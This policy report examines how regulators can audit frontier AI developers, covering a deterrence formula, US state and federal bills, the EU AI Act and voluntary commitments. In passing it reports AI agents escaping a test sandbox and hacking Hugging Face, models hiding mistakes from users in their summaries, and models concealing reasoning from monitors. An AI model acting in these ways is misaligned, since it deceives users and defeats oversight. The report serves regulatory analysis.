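# How often and how credibly regulators can audit frontier AI developers

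## What developers know and regulators do not, and how an audit deters concealment

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts the cut-off at systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are well within that limit. These companies test their systems and use them internally before anyone outside sees them, and they learn things that matter to public safety, such as a bad test result or a safeguard that does not work. A regulator finds out only if the company discloses this information or someone inspects the company.

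In an audit, a regulator or an independent third party with access to non-public information checks whether a developer's safety claims are true and whether it has met its duties. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than financial statements, consumer products and food supply chains do.

### What private safety information consists of

Private safety information is what a developer knows about the hazards and safeguards of its systems that outsiders cannot observe. A hazard here is any fact about a system or a company's practice that makes serious harm more likely, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Much of this information came out in 2026, most of it late, so there are real cases to examine.

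Test results are an obvious example of information that developers have and regulators lack. While training its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI found copies of the model writing instructions into their own work summaries that hid mistakes from the user. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to 9 July 2026, and OpenAI published the finding on 16 September. Later that month, the company halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over its own researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If management had overruled those researchers, customers would have had no obvious way of knowing.

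Developers also use AI models internally, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines as use in their own research, development and operations. In November the news site Axios reported that some unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more capable than anything on sale, and that some had concealed their reasoning from the people monitoring them (relayed in Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*). The claims come from unnamed insiders, so they are weak evidence about any particular model. But Anthropic did not dispute the general point. Its spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*.

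The best-known incident of the year began on OpenAI's test systems in July, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI could hardly have kept this private, because Hugging Face noticed. But OpenAI's agents had also taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and Reuters reported in September that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That may well be a fair reading of its own criteria at the time, but nobody outside the company could check that judgement until a journalist found the story.

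Monitoring gaps are harder to see from outside than incidents, because a gap produces no event until something gets through it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Sometimes even the developer does not know about a gap. In March 2026, one staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. An audit can therefore reveal both what a developer is withholding and what it has missed.

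The last kind of information that developers have and regulators lack is about security. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleges that swarms of experimental agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. A break-in like this has no victim outside the company, so no one outside has a reason to report it.

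### Why published reports cannot settle the matter

Suppose a developer publishes six incident reports. An outsider cannot tell from them whether the company knew of six incidents or sixty. More detail in each report would not help, because the doubt is about whether other incidents went unreported.

In September, OpenAI published accounts of six incidents together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases in which a model acts against its instructions or safety constraints. The company called the six an initial set, not a comprehensive account, and warned against using them to judge how often such behaviour occurs. It also conceded, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

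Two months later, California's complaint alleged that OpenAI had told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS noted that this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the allegations, and perhaps most of the cases were trivial. But an outsider with only the published reports could not have known about the additional cases, let alone judged how serious they were.

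According to the state, subpoenas also failed to make OpenAI disclose all it knew about incidents. The state says OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General and will continue to do so.

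The company also controls when it discloses incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the six cases to October 2025, when a model uploaded a file to a public host so that it could cite the file as a source. Financial Express lists what appears to be the same case with a discovery date of 25 May 2026. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to notice it and almost four more to publish it, and only the second delay is a matter of candour. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that, under the new framework, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a little investigation within 12, but set no timetable for complex cases, which would probably include the worst ones.

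The same is true of other developers. In September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that, as of the end of November, companies generally decide how, when and what to report.

Publishing more would help only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. They also expect a smaller share of the relevant information to be public in future. Developers may keep dangerous systems in-house, and they have sound reasons not to publish details that would help someone bypass a safeguard. Some of the information a regulator needs should stay confidential, which is a reason to let a trusted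 outsider see it on the public's behalf.

### Audits, model evaluations and incident reports

A model evaluation measures what a system can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. An incident report describes something that has already happened, and the developer usually writes it. An audit checks claims like those in an evaluation or incident report against evidence that the developer did not select.

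The Hugging Face case illustrates the differences between an evaluation, an incident report and an audit. The agents escaped during an evaluation of their hacking ability, and OpenAI's later account of the escape was an incident report. An auditor might have checked beforehand whether the test environment was isolated. OpenAI had failed to confirm that it was, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states sent the company in August. Even an excellent evaluation can leave this unchecked. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluations have tested models through a remote connection, with no view of the developer's live internal systems.

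The same goes for developers' reviews of themselves. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and reported in July that Claude had broken into three organisations. The review was serious and the disclosure useful, but an auditor would still want to know how Anthropic chose the runs, what counted as a break-in, and whether anyone had rechecked the borderline cases.

### Two purposes: informing the regulator and changing conduct

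An audit can be useful for the problems it finds, even when the developer is hiding nothing. As far as anyone knows, Anthropic was hiding nothing when METR spent three weeks there, and the value of that work came entirely from the vulnerabilities METR found. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart also found safety problems when they tested models before release, and that developers then fixed them.

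An audit can also be useful because the developer behaves differently while expecting it. A company that expects an outsider to read its incident log has a reason to report embarrassing incidents early, and perhaps to fix the safeguards that failed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that expecting a review may lead developers to invest earlier in stronger safeguards, which is plausible but not established for AI.

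Informing the regulator and deterring concealment do not always go together. A surprise investigation after a disaster may inform the regulator very well, but it cannot deter conduct that has already happened. A programme that deters perfectly will find no concealment, so it will look like a waste of money if it is judged by the number of its findings. The number of problems that audits uncover is therefore a poor measure of whether they work, unless one also knows what developers would have done without them.

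### The deterrence condition

A small piece of arithmetic makes the second purpose precise. Take a developer that knows of a reportable hazard. It can report the hazard, or it can commit concealment, which means knowing and not reporting. Four quantities matter:

- *g* is what the developer gains from concealment that nobody detects, compared with reporting. It might be a release that goes ahead on time.
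- *f* is what the developer loses if an audit catches it, over and above the gain, which it then forfeits.
- *q*, the audit probability, is the chance that an audit happens in a given period.
- *d*, the detection probability, is the chance that an audit finds the concealed hazard once it happens.

The chance of getting caught is *q* × *d*. With that probability the developer loses *f*, and otherwise it keeps *g*. Concealment is therefore worth, on average, (1 − *qd*) × *g* − *qd* × *f*, which simplifies to *g* − *qd*(*g* + *f*). Reporting is worth zero on this scale. A developer that cares only about the average outcome has no reason to conceal when

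*q* × *d* × (*g* + *f*) ≥ *g*.

With invented values of 10 for *g* and 40 for *f*, the chance of getting caught has to be at least 10/(10 + 40), or one in five. How often audits must happen to produce that chance depends on how good the audits are.

| Detection probability *d* | Audit probability *q* needed | Value of *q* × *d* × 50 (must reach 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 |
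| 0.2 | 1 (a certain audit) | 10 |
| 0.15 | no audit probability is enough | 7.5 even at *q* = 1 |

Halving the quality of the audit doubles the number of audits needed to deter concealment, which a regulator with a large budget might tolerate. But in the last row, where *d* = 0.15, developers still gain from concealment even if the regulator audits every one of them in every period, because the audits miss too much.

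The regulator could raise the penalty instead. If an audit is certain and *d* = 0.15, *f* would have to rise from 40 to about 57, and if *q* is also 0.25, to about 257. In theory, large penalties can make up for weak audits, but only if someone has the legal power to impose them. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court might count differently, and the state also wants an injunction and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, which is roughly the forfeited *g*. Even so, a fine of that size looks small next to the cost of delaying a flagship model by a few weeks.

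### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a single decision, but developers and regulators deal with each other repeatedly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises the theory of repeated dealings in a discussion of how AI agents might trade with one another. Where records of past behaviour exist, future partners can see bad conduct and punish it, which can sustain cooperation without a fine. For a developer, this adds future losses to *f*. The paper also cites a result that such cooperation breaks down if long-lived players can manipulate their records. This result is relevant to AI developers because they write most of their own records.

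Reputation affects both sides of the inequality. A developer caught hiding a hazard loses trust, which raises *f*. But a developer that reports a hazard may also lose trust, and may give its opponents material to use against it. KPBS reported that California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Other developers will have noticed, which may have raised their gain from silence, *g*.

The formula does not cover honest mistakes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that an Israeli contractor, Irregular, oversaw. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive blamed human error and time pressure, saying that isolation controls were not set up as intended. If that is right, nobody weighed *g* against *f* before the break-ins, and no penalty for concealment would have prevented them, though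 a better inspection of the set-up might have.

The formula also hides most of the practical difficulty. It does not explain why *d* should be 0.8 rather than 0.15, which depends on what auditors are allowed to see and how hard they look. The audit probability *q* refers to "a given period" without fixing its length, although a developer can train, use and replace a model between two annual visits. Using a single value of *q* also assumes that the developer cannot tell when the audit will come. If it knows the date, it faces a certain audit on that day and none on the others, and it can hide problems beforehand. Deterrence also depends on the *q* that the developer believes in. A regulator that has announced frequent audits may prefer to save money by skipping them once developers seem to comply, and developers can anticipate this.

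The regulator can reduce *g*, the difference to the developer between staying silent and coming forward, by lowering the penalty for developers that come forward. The formula also applies only if the developer already knows about the hazard. A company that would rather not face the choice can run fewer tests, which makes it less likely to find a hazard.

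## Audit duties and powers in law and in voluntary agreements

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier developers to undergo safety audits. Illinois has passed a law that will require them starting in 2028. The European Commission can already examine the most capable models but is not required to do so on any schedule. All other audit provisions are either bills in Congress or voluntary commitments by companies.

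Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 7 July. The Act includes an audit duty that has no equivalent in California or New York, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The three states' laws are otherwise similar, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers have to publish a safety framework (their own written protocols for managing catastrophic risk), publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

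The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats. They introduced the bill on 23 July, and it has not become law.

The table compares these regimes with a narrower federal bill on testing before release and with the companies' own promises. "No provision" means the text neither grants nor forbids something.

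| Regime | Who examines, and who starts it | Minimum frequency | Unannounced? | Access | Maximum penalty | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Third party that the developer hires | Once a year | No provision | Materials "reasonably necessary" | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Third party that the developer hires | Once a year | No provision | Materials, records, staff and systems | $1 million per violation per day | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
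| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Licensed verifier that the developer hires; the government can order extra assessments | Every six months | Extra assessments "at any time", no provision on notice | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | $1 million per violation per day | Summary and redacted report within 30 days; full report to the government |
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission's AI Office or experts it appoints, on the Commission's initiative | None | No, access follows a reasoned request with a deadline | The model, including source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No duty to publish findings |
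| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (laws) | No audit duty | None | No provision | No provision | None for audits | Developer describes any outside evaluation |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | National Security Agency, before release | Each release or substantial modification | No, the developer's release plans start the review | The model and information on training, tests and deployment plans | Not reported | Not reported |
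| Embedded evaluators (company promises) | Evaluators whom the company admits | None in common; Anthropic promises an ongoing arrangement | Not promised | "Employee-like" | None | No common rule |

### Who chooses the auditor and the date

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some AI developers to hire and pay a third-party auditor every year. It applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer chooses the auditor, who must have relevant expertise, but no state body licenses auditors or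 approves the choice.

The Act sets a minimum audit frequency but no date within the year and no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a developer could schedule its audit for a quiet period between two model releases. The audit clause does not provide for unannounced visits, and they seem unlikely because the developer hires the auditor and can impose security rules on the visit. The clause also gives the state no way to start an extra audit after an incident.

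The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a similar annual audit of "large" developers, which are those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period count as "very large" and would also have to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The developer would still choose the verifier, but only from those with a licence.

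The verifier would work continuously. It would set its own reporting schedule based on how severe the risks are and how fast they change, but would have to report at least every six months. If it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report. This would shift much of the control over timing from the developer to the verifier.

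The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security require an extra assessment of a very large developer "at any time" to check earlier findings, see whether the company had fixed known problems, or follow a significant change in risk, for example after an incident. This power is closer to a surprise audit than anything in the other texts, but still some way short of one. The Under Secretary would not send inspectors, and could only order the developer to obtain an assessment or the verifier to write one. The bill has no provision on how much notice the developer gets. A verifier already at work could ask for a log without warning, and the developer would have to give it "timely access upon request", though the two could disagree about what counts as timely.

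Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission decides when to audit a developer. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, mostly through its AI Office. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, if the documents do not settle whether the developer complies or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Act sets no minimum number of evaluations. A request for access must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, so the developer knows about the evaluation in advance. Article 92 does not let the AI Office enter a company's premises.

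California has no audit duty for frontier developers, but two bills dealt with auditors. As introduced by Senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, SB 813 proposed to let private bodies designated by the state's Attorney General certify developers who volunteer, and to give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. As introduced, neither bill would have required frontier developers to undergo audits.

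### What the auditor has to check

Law firms summarise the scope of the Illinois audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general, while Wilson Sonsini limits it to the safety framework requirements. The Act refers to "the requirements of this Section" (Section 10), which covers the framework, the reports on new models, and false or misleading statements about risk. The duty to report incidents to the state is in Section 15.

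On a plain reading, nobody has to check whether the developer has reported every incident it knew of. This omission is strange because outsiders doubted whether OpenAI's six published cases were complete. An auditor would still learn something about incidents, because Section 10 requires the developer's framework to cover them and requires the developer to follow its framework. The drafters also considered incident reports in Section 17, which lets a developer comply with a federal law instead of the Illinois one only if the federal law requires audits that cover incident reporting.

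Even a complete check of incident reports might turn up little, because the Illinois definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model or theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring can count without an injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's definition is also narrow. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the Hugging Face breach triggered no mandatory report under SB 53.

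The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition, so any loss of control of a frontier model would count. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had happened. If the more than 80 episodes in California's complaint against OpenAI were what the state alleges, and involved models above the computing threshold, all of them might have been reportable. For an auditor looking for concealment, the definition of a reportable hazard matters as much as access, because a developer that stays silent about a hazard breaches the reporting duty only if the duty covers that hazard.

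The regimes also differ on whether the auditor must judge how good the safeguards are. In Illinois, the framework must address ten topics, including cybersecurity and risks from internal use, but the company largely decides what to promise on each. The auditor checks whether the company kept those promises, and a vague framework is easy to comply with. The annual audit in the federal bill also checks compliance with the developer's own framework, but according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that framework would have to meet minimum requirements that the government sets.

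The licensed verifiers would have the harder job of judging whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and competent people could disagree widely about whether they are. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had flagged the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so their main risk would be losing the licence.

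Both texts cover models that a developer uses only internally and require the developer to summarize its own assessments of the risk from that use every three months. The developer can specify another reasonable schedule, though under the federal bill the government has to agree to it. By default, an Illinois regulator would therefore receive these summaries four times as often as an auditor checks the developer.

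### What the auditor sees and who reads the report

Illinois gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The clause does not mention interviews with staff or access to running systems. An auditor could argue that some of this is necessary, but would have to persuade the developer, who is also its client. The federal bill covers access to personnel and systems as well as records, and a licensed verifier would have to disclose any material limit on its access in its report. In Europe, the AI Office can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

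In Illinois, the developer receives the audit report and has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit.

State officials who ask for access to the report also get it "with redactions" under the Act. Another clause exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to have some, but the audit clause gives officials no clear right to one. If this reading is correct, the Illinois regulator might have to rely on an audit report that the developer has redacted.

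Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would send each assessment report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General could see the unredacted version and the supporting material on request. If an official thought the public version hid too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to rule on the redactions. The developer would have to tell the verifier within 14 days what it planned to fix in response to the findings, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough.

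### What a violation costs

Illinois caps the penalty, *f* in the deterrence condition, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's Attorney General can enforce it. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, the same cap applies whether a developer fails to have an audit, fails to report an incident, or violates its own framework. A first fine could reach about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the audit duty, which would earn just over $500 million a year, but would be negligible for the largest developers.

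California allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act has the same penalty caps as Illinois's law. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, so their penalties apply to failures to publish or report.

The federal bill's cap is also $1 million per violation, but each day that a violation continues counts as a new one. A developer that refused a verifier access for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, and one that withheld a reportable incident for 90 days after the deadline could owe up to $90 million. This daily increase would give a company that has already missed the deadline a reason to report sooner. Neither the Illinois penalty clause nor the federal bill sets a lower penalty for a developer that reports its own violation.

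The bill has much stronger sanctions for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that defied a suspension order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, so an audit could lead fairly directly to a suspension.

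The European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the cap would be €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider as much for refusing access to a model, or for giving false information in reply to a formal request, as for the breach the examination was meant to find.

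### Government tests before release

Some members of Congress want the government to do the testing itself. The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model before they first release it or deploy a substantially modified version. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would also see information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, so the review would include part of an audit as well as a test of the model.

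The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension. Release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, but if the government failed to finish in time, the developer could release the product anyway. Without this exception, the government could block a product by doing nothing, so it would have little reason to hurry, and a developer could lose months to a staff shortage. But the exception also means that an agency too understaffed to finish in time would provide no check, and that a developer would gain from anything that slowed the review. Much would depend on whether the deadline was paused while the agency waited for documents.

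The bill would also do little about models that a company keeps for its own use, because release triggers the review. A developer could run a dangerous system internally for a year without having to let the agency examine it.

The bill would replace a voluntary arrangement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Gottheimer thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to fill the gap.

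Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have also proposed mandatory testing before release under the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give companies 15 days to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security, which could then order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might well not have covered it. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

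### What companies have promised

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show compliance with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The developer appoints the evaluators, and the duty is tied to the risk assessment of a particular model, not to a fixed schedule. Developers are exempt if the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

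On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a signatory that delayed its audit or dismissed its auditor would face no legal penalty under it.

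The promises about embedded assessments go further on access, because these assessments give outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on site. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and promised an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access as well. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support, which commits them to very little.

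No outside body can assign evaluators to these companies, so each company decides whom to admit. Charnock and colleagues set out four ways to time a visit: at the developer's discretion, periodically, after a defined event, or unannounced at the evaluator's discretion. They recommend continuous assessment, with periodic visits and follow-up after serious events as a stopgap. Neither chief executive has publicly agreed to unannounced visits, although an evaluator with a permanent desk and a staff login would need them less.

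Publication is more contentious. When METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit research group, worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, the parties agreed on seven questions beforehand and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, according to Goyal and colleagues. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so this right amounts to a veto over the findings, whether or not the company uses it. Charnock and colleagues propose letting the developer redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions.

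Developers have reasons to want more control than that. Evaluators on site will come across trade secrets unrelated to their assignment, and a published finding can end up in a lawsuit. Still, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both limit redactions to listed grounds, which do not include embarrassment. A company that wanted its voluntary assessments to be credible could adopt the same limits now.

### Whether federal law will replace the Illinois audit

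The Illinois audit duty may never take effect. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' earlier draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state rules for three years. That draft had its own audit section, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

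On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum and keep more protective state laws in force. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text had still not been released. Without it, nobody can say whether an annual audit arranged by the developer would count as more protective than a federal scheme with six-monthly reports, or whether the federal rules would override the Illinois duty for the largest companies.

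Timing is also a problem, because the current Congress ends in early January 2027 and a bill that has not passed by then has to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for frontier safety legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain with a Republican in the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act's annual audits would start a year after enactment at the earliest, and licensed verifiers would start work a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. Even if Congress passed the bill early in 2027, its first compliance audits would therefore come at about the same time as those in Illinois.

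## What an audit can find: access, effort and the auditor's independence

An audit uncovers a concealed hazard only if the auditor can reach the evidence, works hard enough to find the problem, and reports it to someone who can act on it. The detection probability *d* is the product of the chances of these three things:

*d* = *a* × *e* × *r*

The chance *d* that an audit finds and reports a problem is *a* × *e* × *r*, where *a* is the chance that the auditor can access the evidence, *e* is the chance that an auditor with access finds the problem, and *r* is the chance that an auditor who finds it reports it. With invented values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, *d* is about 0.5. If fear of losing the client lowers *r* to 0.3, *d* falls to about 0.17.

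In the earlier example, the chance of getting caught had to be at least 0.2 to deter the developer, so an audit with *d* = 0.17 would not be enough even if it were certain to happen. Complete access would raise *d* only to 0.21, which is enough only if the regulator audits in almost every period. The three chances also affect one another, because an auditor who expects the client to suppress a finding has little reason to spend weeks looking for it.

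### What each level of assurance rules out

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how confident an outsider can be in the conclusions. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the audit can reveal | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Remote access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
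| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to key systems; samples of logs, computing records and past incidents; staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; authority to examine any system or decision; internal messages about safety | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
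| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of remote testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That finding would be useful but would reveal almost nothing about the company's other models.

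At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model being audited is the one customers use. The auditor still assumes that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-3 drops most of these assumptions, and its certificates lapse automatically when something important changes. AAL-4 is for cases where a well-funded company may exploit every opportunity to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrow its standard of proof from arms control and suggest that an agreement between the United States and China might need it.

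The audit levels achievable soon are discouraging for anyone who wants audits to catch concealment. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 are good at finding mistakes, which account for many real hazards, but the same audit can have a high *d* for a careless company and a *d* close to zero for one that deliberately hides things.

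An accurate finding can also mislead if the auditor examined the wrong thing. A company may run a riskier model internally than the flagship product the auditor tests. It may change the filters or tools around a model after the audit, or combine components that are safe separately but dangerous together. It may secure its public interface well but protect its stored model weights badly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions.

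An auditor who suspects that a company is withholding evidence needs an independent way to learn what evidence exists. One method is compute accounting, or tracking what a company's chips have been used for. If the company's records don't explain why thousands of chips were busy for a month, the auditor can ask what they were running. Brundage and colleagues also suggest drawing random samples from logs, comparing private documents with public ones, and rewarding whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to treat the refusal as evidence against the company, as financial auditors do.

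### Whether data and computing power can replace access

Developers resist giving auditors access because it can expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with less access could compensate with more data or computing power.

Researchers simulated auditors with small neural networks trained to answer a question about another model. They varied how many of that model's internal layers the simulated auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large its own network was. They recorded the best performance for each combination, then looked for combinations that did equally well. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with more access and few queries, the developer and auditor can trade one resource for the other.

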